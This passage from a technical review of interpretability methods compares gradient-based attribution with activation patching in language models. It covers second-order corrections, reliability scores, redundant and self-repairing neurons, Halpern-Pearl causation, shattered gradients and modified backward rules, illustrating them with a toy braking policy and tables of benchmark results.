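| Names | GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Names | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Names | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Greater-than | Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
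| Greater-than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error for name completion in Pythia-410M. As in the driving example, the patches changed the activations too much for a two-term expansion to be accurate. Using three or more steps avoided the overshoot, but five steps still left an error of 18%, modestly lower than with no correction.

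The errors on factual prompts are harder to explain. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, approaches the actual effect as the number of steps grows, but with ten steps its errors on the three smaller models were 32%, 41% and 64%, almost the same as with the five-step correction. Smooth curvature can't easily explain this. Either the output changes very abruptly somewhere along the integration paths, or the estimates and measurements differ in some other way.

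Correction changed the overall ranking of heads very little, but it mattered for some heads. In GPT-2 small, one head in layer 4 that detects repeated words has an actual effect of 0.765 on the name-completion task, which ranks it 7th out of 144. Its gradient estimate was only 0.174, which ranked it 27th, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 heads by this estimate would never have tested it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404, still only about half of the true effect, and the rank to 12th.

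### Measuring a neuron before or after its nonlinearity

Researchers can patch either the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs or the activation that its nonlinear function produces from that sum. Kramár and colleagues point out that both choices have the same effect when values from another run are actually patched in, because the patched sum produces the patched activation. But the choice greatly changes the gradient estimate. The table gives the median errors that Zhang and Wang found over many components and prompts.

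| Component | Model | Gradient only | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, before its nonlinearity | GPT-2 small | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| Neuron, before its nonlinearity | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron, before its nonlinearity | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neuron, after its nonlinearity | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron, after its nonlinearity | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
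| Attention head | GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention head | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention head | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| All activations at one layer and token | GPT-2 small | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| All activations at one layer and token | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Adding a second-derivative term helps an estimate made before the nonlinearity more than one made after it, because the earlier estimate has to approximate the nonlinearity too. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth version of the rectifier. If a neuron's summed input rises from 0 to 1, GELU's output rises by 0.84, but its slope at 0 predicts a rise of only 0.5. Adding the second-derivative term raises the prediction to 0.90. An estimate made after the nonlinearity starts from the exact change of 0.84. Adding the second-derivative term hardly reduces the small error that remains, so most of that error must come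 from something else.

These figures conflict with one of the paper's main conclusions, that the error comes mostly from the network downstream and not from the component's own nonlinearity. The downstream network is the same in both cases, yet including the neuron's own nonlinearity raises the error from about 4–6% to 35%. As support for their conclusion, Zhang and Wang report that a correction based on the neuron's own curvature, ½f″(z)δ², gave errors above 750%. But by the chain rule, this correction must be multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Their formula leaves out this factor, so its failure doesn't show that the neuron's own curvature is unimportant.

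### Flagging unreliable estimates

The second-derivative term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as its size relative to the estimate,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|).

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. For the braking probability, R is 0.64/0.42, or about 1.5, so the correction is larger than the estimate. For the misranked head in GPT-2 small, R was 1.32.

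A score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. It caught 89% of the bad estimates, those with relative errors above 50% (recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (precision). Out of 1,000 estimates, it would flag 400, of which 144 would be bad, and miss about 18 other bad ones. This is a reasonable trade for screening, where a false alarm requires only one extra check.

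The score performed much better, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.97 instead of 0.70, once they left out the quarter of components whose activations changed least. (This area is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.)

The right threshold depends on the model and the components. In another test on Pythia-410M, the same threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of components, and correcting them reduced the median error by 10%. On Gemma-2-2B it flagged 19%, and correcting them reduced the median error by 30%. For name completion in GPT-2 small, correcting only the heads flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every head, with 28% of the computation.

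Like the gradient, the score depends only on the starting point. In the saturated policy with z = 10(1 − ReLU(1 − h)) − 5 and h = 2, the gradient and the second derivative are both zero, but setting h to 0 changes z by −10. Zhang and Wang's rule flags this estimate, as it does every estimate of exactly zero, but the one-step correction leaves it at zero. The five-step version gives −8, because its last two steps start where the function is no longer flat.

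### The gradient at the midpoint

Another correction uses the gradient halfway between the original activation and its replacement, so it needs no second derivative. When h goes from 1 to 0.8, the braking probability falls by 0.1123. The slope at h = 1 gives an estimated fall of 0.0840, while the slope at h = 0.9 gives 0.1118. If the slope changes at a constant rate, the midpoint slope is too high on one side of the midpoint and too low on the other by the same amount, so the errors cancel. Any remaining error shrinks with the cube of the change in activation.

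*Whose Effect Is It?* tested the gradient estimate on the last hidden state before the output. Replacing that state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, so the true effect is known. The median error of the midpoint estimate was between 0.05% and 3.8%, depending on the model.

The gradient at the starting point also did well there because those test sets contained every pair of prompts in both directions, so the average used the gradients at both ends of each change. Its error was about twice that of the midpoint estimate, and the two errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases. In the driving example, averaging the two end slopes gives 0.1132, which is 0.0009 too high, while the midpoint estimate is 0.0005 too low. Someone who patches in only one direction doesn't get this benefit from the ordinary gradient.

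The last hidden state is an easy case because little computation follows it. Taking the gradient at the midpoint makes little sense for a single component earlier in the network, because it requires a forward pass and a backward pass, while replacing the component requires only a forward pass and gives the exact effect. Moving every component halfway at once requires only one forward and one backward pass in total, but each gradient then also reflects the changes in the other components.

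### Learning the error from a few interventions

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure the error on a sample of neurons and use it to correct the other estimates, without modeling its source. Their method, Guided-AP, makes 256 interventions per layer on each prompt. A few dozen of these are on neurons sampled evenly across the range of estimates. The method takes the median difference between the actual and estimated effects in this sample and adds it to the estimate of every neuron that it doesn't patch. The remaining interventions are on the neurons with the largest estimates.

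This correction works when most of the errors on a prompt have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, it made the average error 17 to 26% lower than when the researchers used the same computing time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the error was 14 to 18% lower. When they recomputed the final outputs at higher numerical precision, the reduction on Gemma was 10 to 23%, so rounding may have caused part of the shared error. The correction mainly improves the estimates for the many unpatched neurons. It helps little in finding only a few important neurons, since both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

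The sample has to be representative. Correcting with the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the task. The target was a total error of 1% of the total size of the effects. On name completion in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reached it in 2.1 seconds per layer, while patching the largest estimates took 16.4 seconds and 2,416 interventions. On subject–verb agreement, patching the 32 largest estimates was enough and took 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 for Guided-AP. On factual prompts, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

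A second version reuses measured errors across prompts, because the gradient estimate tends to be wrong in the same way for the same attention heads. Zhang and colleagues patched heads on some calibration prompts, averaged each head's error, and used that average to correct the head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% and 79% in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Using the calibration measurements directly as estimates of the average effects was 6 to 15 times less accurate. But on name completion in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction increased the error by 52%, probably because they had measured heads mainly on calibration prompts where the heads' estimates were large. They project that the calibration saves computation overall only after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

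### Costs, and an order of work

The table compares the cost of these methods for one pair of prompts.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components |
| Recomputing attention | Less than two more forward passes for all queries and keys |
| GradDrop | Up to one more backward pass per layer |
| One-step correction | About three times as long as attribution patching, with one shared product for all components |
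| Five-step correction | Ten backward passes per component |
| Guided-AP | 256 interventions per layer |
| Activation patching | One forward pass per component |

Zhang and Wang mostly compare their corrections with integrated gradients, which makes the multi-step correction look more efficient than it is. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, integrated gradients with ten steps takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt if it treats each head separately, and so does the five-step correction. Patching every head takes 1,024 forward passes and has no approximation error.

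The one-step correction saves computation only if a single product with the Hessian covers all components at once. The correction for component i is then ½ Σⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which includes its interactions with every other component, whereas the effect of patching i alone involves only the j = i term. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove these interactions for attention heads by averaging products taken with random combinations of signs. The interactions then cancel on average, but they add noise.

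Zhang and Wang call their own procedure "Screen–Flag–Fix". Combined with the interventions that Kramár and colleagues recommend, and allowing for these costs, the order of work is:

1. Screen every component with attribution patching. Use activations from after the nonlinearity for neurons, and recompute the attention weights for queries and keys. Add GradDrop if there is only one pair of prompts.
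2. Flag the estimates with high reliability scores, and any that are exactly or nearly zero even though the activation changed a lot.
3. Correct the flagged estimates with a shared one-step correction, or correct all of them from a small representative sample of interventions. If there are few enough flagged components to patch, skip this step.
4. Intervene on the components with the largest estimates after correction, and on any flagged ones whose rank is still in doubt. Then patch random groups of the rest to limit the size of any effect that the ranking missed.

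If the conclusion depends on whether a component is necessary or sufficient, the researcher should patch it in both directions in the last step, because of the interactions Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe.

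## Neurons that duplicate, cancel or compensate for one another

Even an exact patch tests one neuron while the others beside it keep their values, but neurons often act jointly. Two neurons may be redundant, or each may have an effect only in combination with the other. Later parts of the network may also compensate for whatever a researcher removes. In these cases, neither a neuron's gradient nor its individual effect can settle whether it matters for the decision.

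### Duplicates and partners

Suppose the driving policy has two obstacle neurons, one fed by a camera and one by radar, and responds to whichever is more active:

z = 10 × max(h₁, h₂) − 5.

With an obstacle ahead, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.9, so z = 5 and the probability of braking is 0.993. The gradient of z is 10 with respect to h₁ and 0 with respect to h₂, because a small change in the less active neuron doesn't change the maximum. Setting h₁ to 0 lowers z only to 4, and setting h₂ to 0 doesn't change z. Setting both to 0 lowers z to −5 and the probability of braking to 0.007.

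The gradient therefore assigns all the credit to a neuron that the policy doesn't need and none to h₂, which could cause the braking by itself. If h₂ were 1.1 instead of 0.9, it would get all the credit, although the policy would behave almost identically.

Now suppose that both sensors have to detect an obstacle for the car to brake, so that z = 10h₁h₂ − 5. With an obstacle ahead, both activations are 1, and multiplying the gradient by the activation gives 10 for each neuron. Each value is the correct effect of removing that neuron alone, but their sum counts the joint effect of 10 twice, as in the earlier policy that needed both its neurons. On a clear road, both activations are 0. The gradient is 10h₂ for h₁ and 10h₁ for h₂, so both gradients are also 0. Both neurons look irrelevant, yet switching them on together would make the car brake.

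*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* recommends testing in both directions, because noising finds neurons that only work together and denoising finds duplicates. But both tests can miss every neuron in a larger group if they change only one at a time. For example, if the car brakes whenever at least two of three neurons are active, it still brakes after one of three active neurons is removed, and switching on one of three inactive neurons isn't enough to make it brake.

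### Overdetermination

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined if it has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. In the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalized, the test of whether a throw was a cause is whether the bottle would have broken without it. The bottle would have broken if only Suzy or only Billy had thrown, so neither throw seems to be a cause. Likewise, the car would have braked if only h₁ or only h₂ had been removed, so by this test neither neuron seems to be a cause of the braking.

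*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* argues that such redundancy is rare in everyday life but common in neural networks, which often keep working after researchers delete large parts of them. But it concedes that causes in a network usually add up, so each has some measurable effect, and that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causation using counterfactuals in altered circumstances, called contingencies. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions of the definition. In the original and updated versions, an event is a cause if removing it prevents the effect when some other variables are set to chosen values, and if the event remains sufficient for the effect under that contingency. The braking depends on each of h₁ and h₂ when the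 other is set to 0, so both neurons are causes.

The modified version allows a researcher to hold other variables only at the values they actually had, so the pair of duplicates is the cause and each neuron is only part of it. With an obstacle ahead, each of the two partners is a cause under all three versions, because removing either one stops the braking even when no other variable is held fixed. On a clear road, either partner's inactivity is enough to keep the car going, so under the modified version the cause is their joint inactivity.

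Halpern uses an election to show why the choice of contingencies matters. Candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. The original and updated versions count A's voters as causes of the victory, but not B's. If there is also a candidate C, who gets no votes, these versions count B's voters as causes too. This is because if eight of A's voters had switched to C, one of B's voters could have produced a tie by also switching to C. The modified version still doesn't count B's voters as causes. A network offers far more contingencies than an election, so a definition that allows any of them could count a great many neurons as causes.

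*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) relates the definition to the NESS test in law, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Each duplicate neuron passes this test because it is sufficient alone.

### Backups and self-repair

In another version of the story, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Removing Suzy's throw still doesn't save the bottle. But the modified definition lets a researcher hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. With that fact fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Holding facts fixed in this way doesn't make Billy's throw a cause.

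A policy can contain the same arrangement. Let

z = 10(h + b) − 5, with b = ReLU(x − 2h),

where x is 1 if there is an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Near an obstacle, h = 1, so the backup neuron b is off and z = 5. Setting h to 0 switches b on, and z is still 5. Yet the gradient of z with respect to h is 10, because a small change in h leaves b off. The gradient estimate of −10 is wrong about the intervention, but it is exactly the effect of removing h while holding b at its actual value. It therefore agrees with Halpern's verdict that h caused the braking.

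Researchers found backup components in language models before they could explain them well. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then compared the direct and total effects on the answer's logit. The direct effect is the change in the logit when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when later components can respond.

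They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since damage to one layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In most layers it was smaller. For instance, after they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. Some later blocks of neurons that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training, so dropout couldn't explain the compensation.

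In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models from several families compensate on ordinary text when a single attention head is removed, and they identified two mechanisms for this. The compensation was partial on average, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

One mechanism of self-repair is erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The other mechanism is normalization. Before computing logits, the model divides its final state by a measure of the state's size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.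 They caution that this compensation looks like a side effect of the arithmetic, and that other cases of self-repair may also come from putting the network into unnatural states.

### Compensation that a gradient registers

The gradient includes the effect of compensation that responds to small changes. In the erasure example, the gradient is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which matches the effect of removing the head. The gradient leaves out any backup that switches on only after a large change, like b in the driving policy.

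Normalization is an intermediate case. Suppose a logit difference is u/√(u² + 9), where u is the sum of two neurons' contributions, each equal to 2, and the 9 comes from the rest of the state. The logit difference is then 4/5 = 0.8. Removing one neuron would lower it by 0.4 if the divisor stayed at 5, but the divisor shrinks, so the actual fall is 0.25. Multiplying the gradient by the change in the neuron's contribution predicts a fall of 0.14, so this estimate includes the compensation but overstates it.

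Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and the relationship was close to linear. They then computed the next layer's local response along the strongest directions of that contribution. The responses clustered around −1, which cancels a change completely, and around +0.5, which reinforces it. A backward pass uses these local responses, so the gradient includes the correction's effect. The researchers suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

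If the cancellation is complete, both the gradient and the total effect are zero, even though the neuron is busy. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* compares this to a hiker who ducks under a falling boulder. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't save the hiker. (When cancellation is only nearly complete, small errors in the gradient can hide a real effect, which is the problem GradDrop addresses.)

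One remedy is to measure effects on an internal feature instead of on the model's answer. In a small language model's circuit for continuing numbered lists, a feature for "next item in a sequence" had no visible inputs. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* measured effects on that feature and found earlier features that detect numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

### Redundancy inside attention

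*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of compensation, caused by the softmax in an attention head. Because the head's attention weights always add up to one, lowering one token's score raises the other tokens' weights. If those tokens carry the same information, the head's output hardly changes.

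Let a_j be the score of token j, s_j its weight, and g_j the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the score is

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_(k≠j) s_k (g_j − g_k).

Each term is small if the other token has little weight or if the two tokens have the same influence. Suppose three tokens have weights 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002 and values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.998, and its gradient with respect to the first token's score is 0.499 × 0.002, or about 0.001. Removing the first token lowers the output only to 0.996, but removing the first two lowers it to 0.

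This case differs from the saturated attention that Kramár and colleagues corrected by recomputing the softmax. Recomputing it here would still give an answer close to zero, which would be correct because removing one of the two tokens does almost nothing.

Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the most influential 1% of attention weights and found them in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In the cases they tested, removing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. This is close to the demonstration of overdetermination that was missing in 2024, although it concerns attention scores, not neurons.

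Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the weights. At a temperature of 2, the third weight in the example rises from 0.002 to 0.03, so the gradient no longer almost vanishes.
- It treats the divisor in normalization as a constant. In the normalization example, this gives the direct effect of 0.4.
- It divides the gradient by two wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If the input is 3 and the network multiplies 4 × 3 by 5 × 3, the product is 180, but the gradient times the input is 360.

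Dividing by two gives each of the two partners 5, which adds up to their joint effect of 10. But Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the division is wrong for a component that feeds only one of the two quantities. Removing h₁ alone still lowers z by 10.

One benchmark keeps only a model's highest-ranked connections and measures how much of its behavior remains. GIM averaged 2.13 on this measure, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for the plain gradient estimate. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM scored about the same as integrated gradients.

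The softmax correction may account for little of this gain. In a related test, Edin and colleagues scored the words of a prompt and measured how much the prediction depended on the top-scoring ones. On yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2-2B, the full method scored 0.59. The score fell to 0.53 without the softmax correction, 0.37 without the constant divisor, and 0.09 without the division by two. In several other models, removing the softmax correction made almost no difference.

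GIM's scores estimate joint effects, so we shouldn't expect them to match the effects of patching one component at a time. Edin and colleagues argue that the joint effect is the right target only if a change would alter the interacting scores together. This is hard to determine in a deep network, so they assume that it always would.

### Direct contribution and total effect

A component's direct contribution to the output leaves out any effect it has through later layers. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared direct contributions with patching in two reward models, networks that score a response with a single number for use in training language models. The score is a weighted sum over the final state, which is itself the sum of every layer's output, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per component.

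In one model, for a pair of responses that differed in helpfulness, the largest contributions came from the last three blocks of neurons, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9. The largest patching effects came from the first two blocks of neurons and the first attention layer, at 30.3, 11.5 and 6.1. Across 64 components, the average rank correlation between contributions and patching effects was −0.26 in this model and −0.03 in the other. These figures are based on three pairs of responses per model.

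Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy, with other paths making up for the loss of a late block. This can't fully explain the result for the last block, because only normalization and the weighted sum follow it. The two measures also differ in that the contributions include only what a component writes at the final token, whereas patching replaced its output at every token. Replacing the first block's output everywhere replaces much of the network's information about the response, so a large effect is unsurprising even without redundancy.

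The comparison is evidence against judging a component's importance by the size of its direct contribution to the output, which leaves out every path through later layers. It isn't evidence against the gradient test, because an ordinary backward pass includes those paths.

### Testing neurons together

The remedy that takes the least compute is to remove the neurons already found and compute the gradients again. Setting h₁ to 0 gives its duplicate h₂ a gradient of 10, and setting h to 0 in the backup policy gives b a gradient of 10 too. Each round takes one more forward pass and one more backward pass. But this method can't start when every gradient is zero, as in the example of the two partners on a clear road.

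Intervening on pairs avoids that problem but can require many more tests. A shortlist of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs, and one layer of Gemma-2-9B contains about 103 million pairs. Testing every combination of neurons from a set of 30 would take over a billion forward passes.

The interaction between two neurons is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects. Removing both duplicates lowers z by 9 more than that sum, while removing both partners lowers z by 10 less, so the sign of the interaction distinguishes duplicates from partners. Second derivatives can estimate interactions without testing the removal of every pair. For the partners, the mixed derivative, ∂²z/∂h₁∂h₂, is 10 even on a clear road. For the duplicates it is zero, because the maximum has a kink and no curvature. Edin and colleagues also note that higher-order gradients require prohibitive memory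 and computation.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint effect fairly among the contributors. A neuron's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the neurons are switched on one at a time, taken over every possible order. For the duplicates, h₁ adds 10 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is 5.5, while the value of h₂ is 4.5. The table compares the scores near an obstacle, with zero as the reference value.

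| Score | Duplicate h₁ | Duplicate h₂ | Partner h₁ | Partner h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fall in z when removed alone | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |

The Shapley values give both duplicates credit, but they are nearly the same for duplicates as for partners, so they don't show whether removing one neuron would stop the car. Computing exact Shapley values also requires testing every combination of neurons, so in practice researchers can only average over a sample of orderings of the neurons.

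*Matryoshka attribution* learns a ranking instead. Each training step picks a random number of components to keep and moves the rest toward their values on a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores so that the kept components better preserve the original behavior. The paper shows that a single step of this training gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Further steps let each score depend on which other components the ranking already keeps. The paper's experiments on individual neurons used 5,000 training steps and produced a ranking for a whole task, not for one decision.

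On the benchmark where GIM did well, *Matryoshka attribution* reports an average score of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Scores are not capped at 1, so a circuit can also score higher by favoring the answer more strongly than the full model does. On a second measure, which gives higher scores to small circuits that keep the model's preferred answer, integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better.

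A method trained to preserve behavior with few components is also unlikely to rank both duplicates highly, because once it keeps h₁, adding h₂ changes nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models (2025)* considers the opposite test, which removes the circuit and checks whether the rest of the network still produces the behavior. If a circuit contains only one of two duplicates, the other still works after the removal, so a complete circuit has to include both. If two neurons are partners, removing either one stops the behavior, so this test can't detect that the circuit is missing the other.

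## Noisy, unstable and manipulable gradients

In the example of the duplicate obstacle neurons, a small change in one activation can move all the credit from one neuron to the other. A deep network has thousands of such switching points between an early neuron and the output, so the early neuron's gradient can differ greatly between two almost identical situations, even if the policy chooses the same action in both.

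### Shattered gradients

In a network of rectifiers, a neuron's gradient is a sum over active paths. Changing the input switches some rectifiers on and others off, which changes which paths are active. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this in untrained networks with one input number, one output number and 200 rectifiers per layer. They computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. The slope changed gradually from one input to the next in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which neighboring values are unrelated.

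Counting paths explains why. In their analysis, half of the rectifiers in a layer are active for any one input, but only a quarter are active for both inputs in a typical pair. With N neurons per layer, each extra layer multiplies the number of active paths by N/2 and the number active for both inputs by N/4, so the shared fraction halves. Because the weights are random, only shared paths make the two gradients resemble each other. For a neuron with L layers between it and the output, the correlation between its gradients on two inputs is therefore 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

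Skip connections reduce this effect. A skip connection adds a layer's input directly to its output, which creates a path that is active for every input. With skip connections alone, the correlation across L layers is (3/4)^L, or 0.06 for ten layers. It falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L, if the network also uses batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard average and spread. The predicted correlation for 100 layers is then 0.1, and it rises to 0.7 if the network also multiplies each layer's own contribution by 0.1.

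L counts only the layers above the neuron, so the correlation is no lower for a late neuron in a deep network than for a neuron in a shallow one. With two layers above the neuron, the correlation is 1/4. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the gradient of a logit difference is the difference between two output weights, so it is the same in every situation unless there is a normalization step between the neuron and the output.

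The formula also overstates the problem for trained policies. It assumes random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. It assumes a typical pair of inputs too, but two consecutive camera images probably activate mostly the same neurons. If 98% of the rectifiers active for one image are also active for the next, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.98^L, which is still 0.36 after 50 layers. Language models have skip connections around every layer, so their gradients should shatter far less than 1/2^L implies, though early neurons probably still have noisier gradients than late ones.

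### Averaging over noise

A shattered gradient is still a correct derivative, but it holds only over a tiny range. Suppose the driving policy's logit difference has a small ripple:

z = 4h − 2 + 0.05 sin(200h).

The ripple never changes z by more than 0.05, but it makes the slope vary between −6 and 14. At h = 1 the slope is 8.9, so the estimated effect of setting h to 0 is −8.9, while the actual effect is −4.0.

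Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found similar swings in an image classifier. They moved gradually from an image to a noisy copy that looked identical to a human. The classifier was correct all the way, but the gradient for a single pixel changed sharply. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input n times and average the gradients:

(1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x + ε_i).

In the ripple example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to h brings the expected slope back to 4. The average slope over 50 samples would typically be off by about 1.

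For images, *SmoothGrad* (2017) recommends noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range and reports little improvement beyond 50 samples. Its results were judged by eye, so they show that averaging gives cleaner pictures, not that it predicts interventions better. The paper also acknowledges that the scattered pixels in an unsmoothed map may matter to the classifier. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise pushes some inputs outside their valid range, which introduces another error. Adding noise to a rectifier's activation would have the same drawback, because it would produce negative values, which a rectifier never outputs.

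### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but computes it with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the output among the components that produced it. It then multiplies the result by the change in activation, as attribution patching does. Like GIM, RelP treats the divisor in normalization as a constant and, in models that multiply two activations together, halves the gradient at each multiplication.

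RelP also changes how the backward pass treats a neuron's nonlinearity. GELU multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x, and RelP treats this factor as a constant. At x = −1, the factor is 0.159 and the output is −0.159, while GELU's slope is −0.083. Raising x to 0 raises the output by 0.159. RelP's rule gives exactly this change, whereas extrapolating from the slope gives a fall of 0.083. But raising x only to −0.9 lowers the output slightly, consistent with the slope, whereas RelP's rule gives a rise.

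A modified rule therefore doesn't compute a derivative. Unlike a nonzero gradient, a nonzero RelP score doesn't guarantee that some small change in the neuron alters the output. Evidence for such a rule has to come from interventions.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on the name-completion task in eight language models. RelP correlated more strongly with activation patching in 23 of 24 comparisons. The table shows the results for five of the models.

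| Model | Attention layers, gradient | Attention layers, RelP | Blocks of neurons, gradient | Blocks of neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

These correlations are for the outputs of whole layers, with effects averaged over prompts, so they don't show how well RelP scores single neurons. A few extreme values can also dominate such a correlation. In GPT-2 small, the plain gradient was particularly unreliable for the first block of neurons, which may account for much of the gap in that model.

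Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, tested a similar rule on individual neurons in attention heads. They looked for small sets of neurons that would make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without examples in the prompt. They scored each neuron by its modified gradient times the difference in its average activation between prompts with and without examples. They then scaled that difference and added it to the highest-scoring neurons. Their full method then revises the choice of neurons and the strength of each intervention in up to 50 optimization steps. The table gives accuracy averaged over three models and two kinds of task.

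| Method | 64 neurons | 2,560 to 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Modified gradient | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Modified gradient, then refinement | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Of the method's two parts, the modified gradient and the refinement, only the refinement contributes consistently, although Ernst and colleagues conclude that both do. With 64 neurons, the modified gradient beat the plain one in only three of the six combinations of model and task type. Some of the 16 neurons with the highest modified scores on the translation task lowered the correct answer's logit when the researchers intervened on them.

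### Checks with random weights

Guided backpropagation is an older modified rule for images, which sets negative gradients to zero at each rectifier. It produces sharp pictures, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that these pictures hardly depend on what the network has learned. They used two checks:

- **Random weights.** They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new saliency map with the original. They also randomized single layers.
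- **Random labels.** They trained the same kind of network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

A map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the activations of the last convolutional layer, which makes it the closest of the tested methods to a gradient test on neurons. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random.

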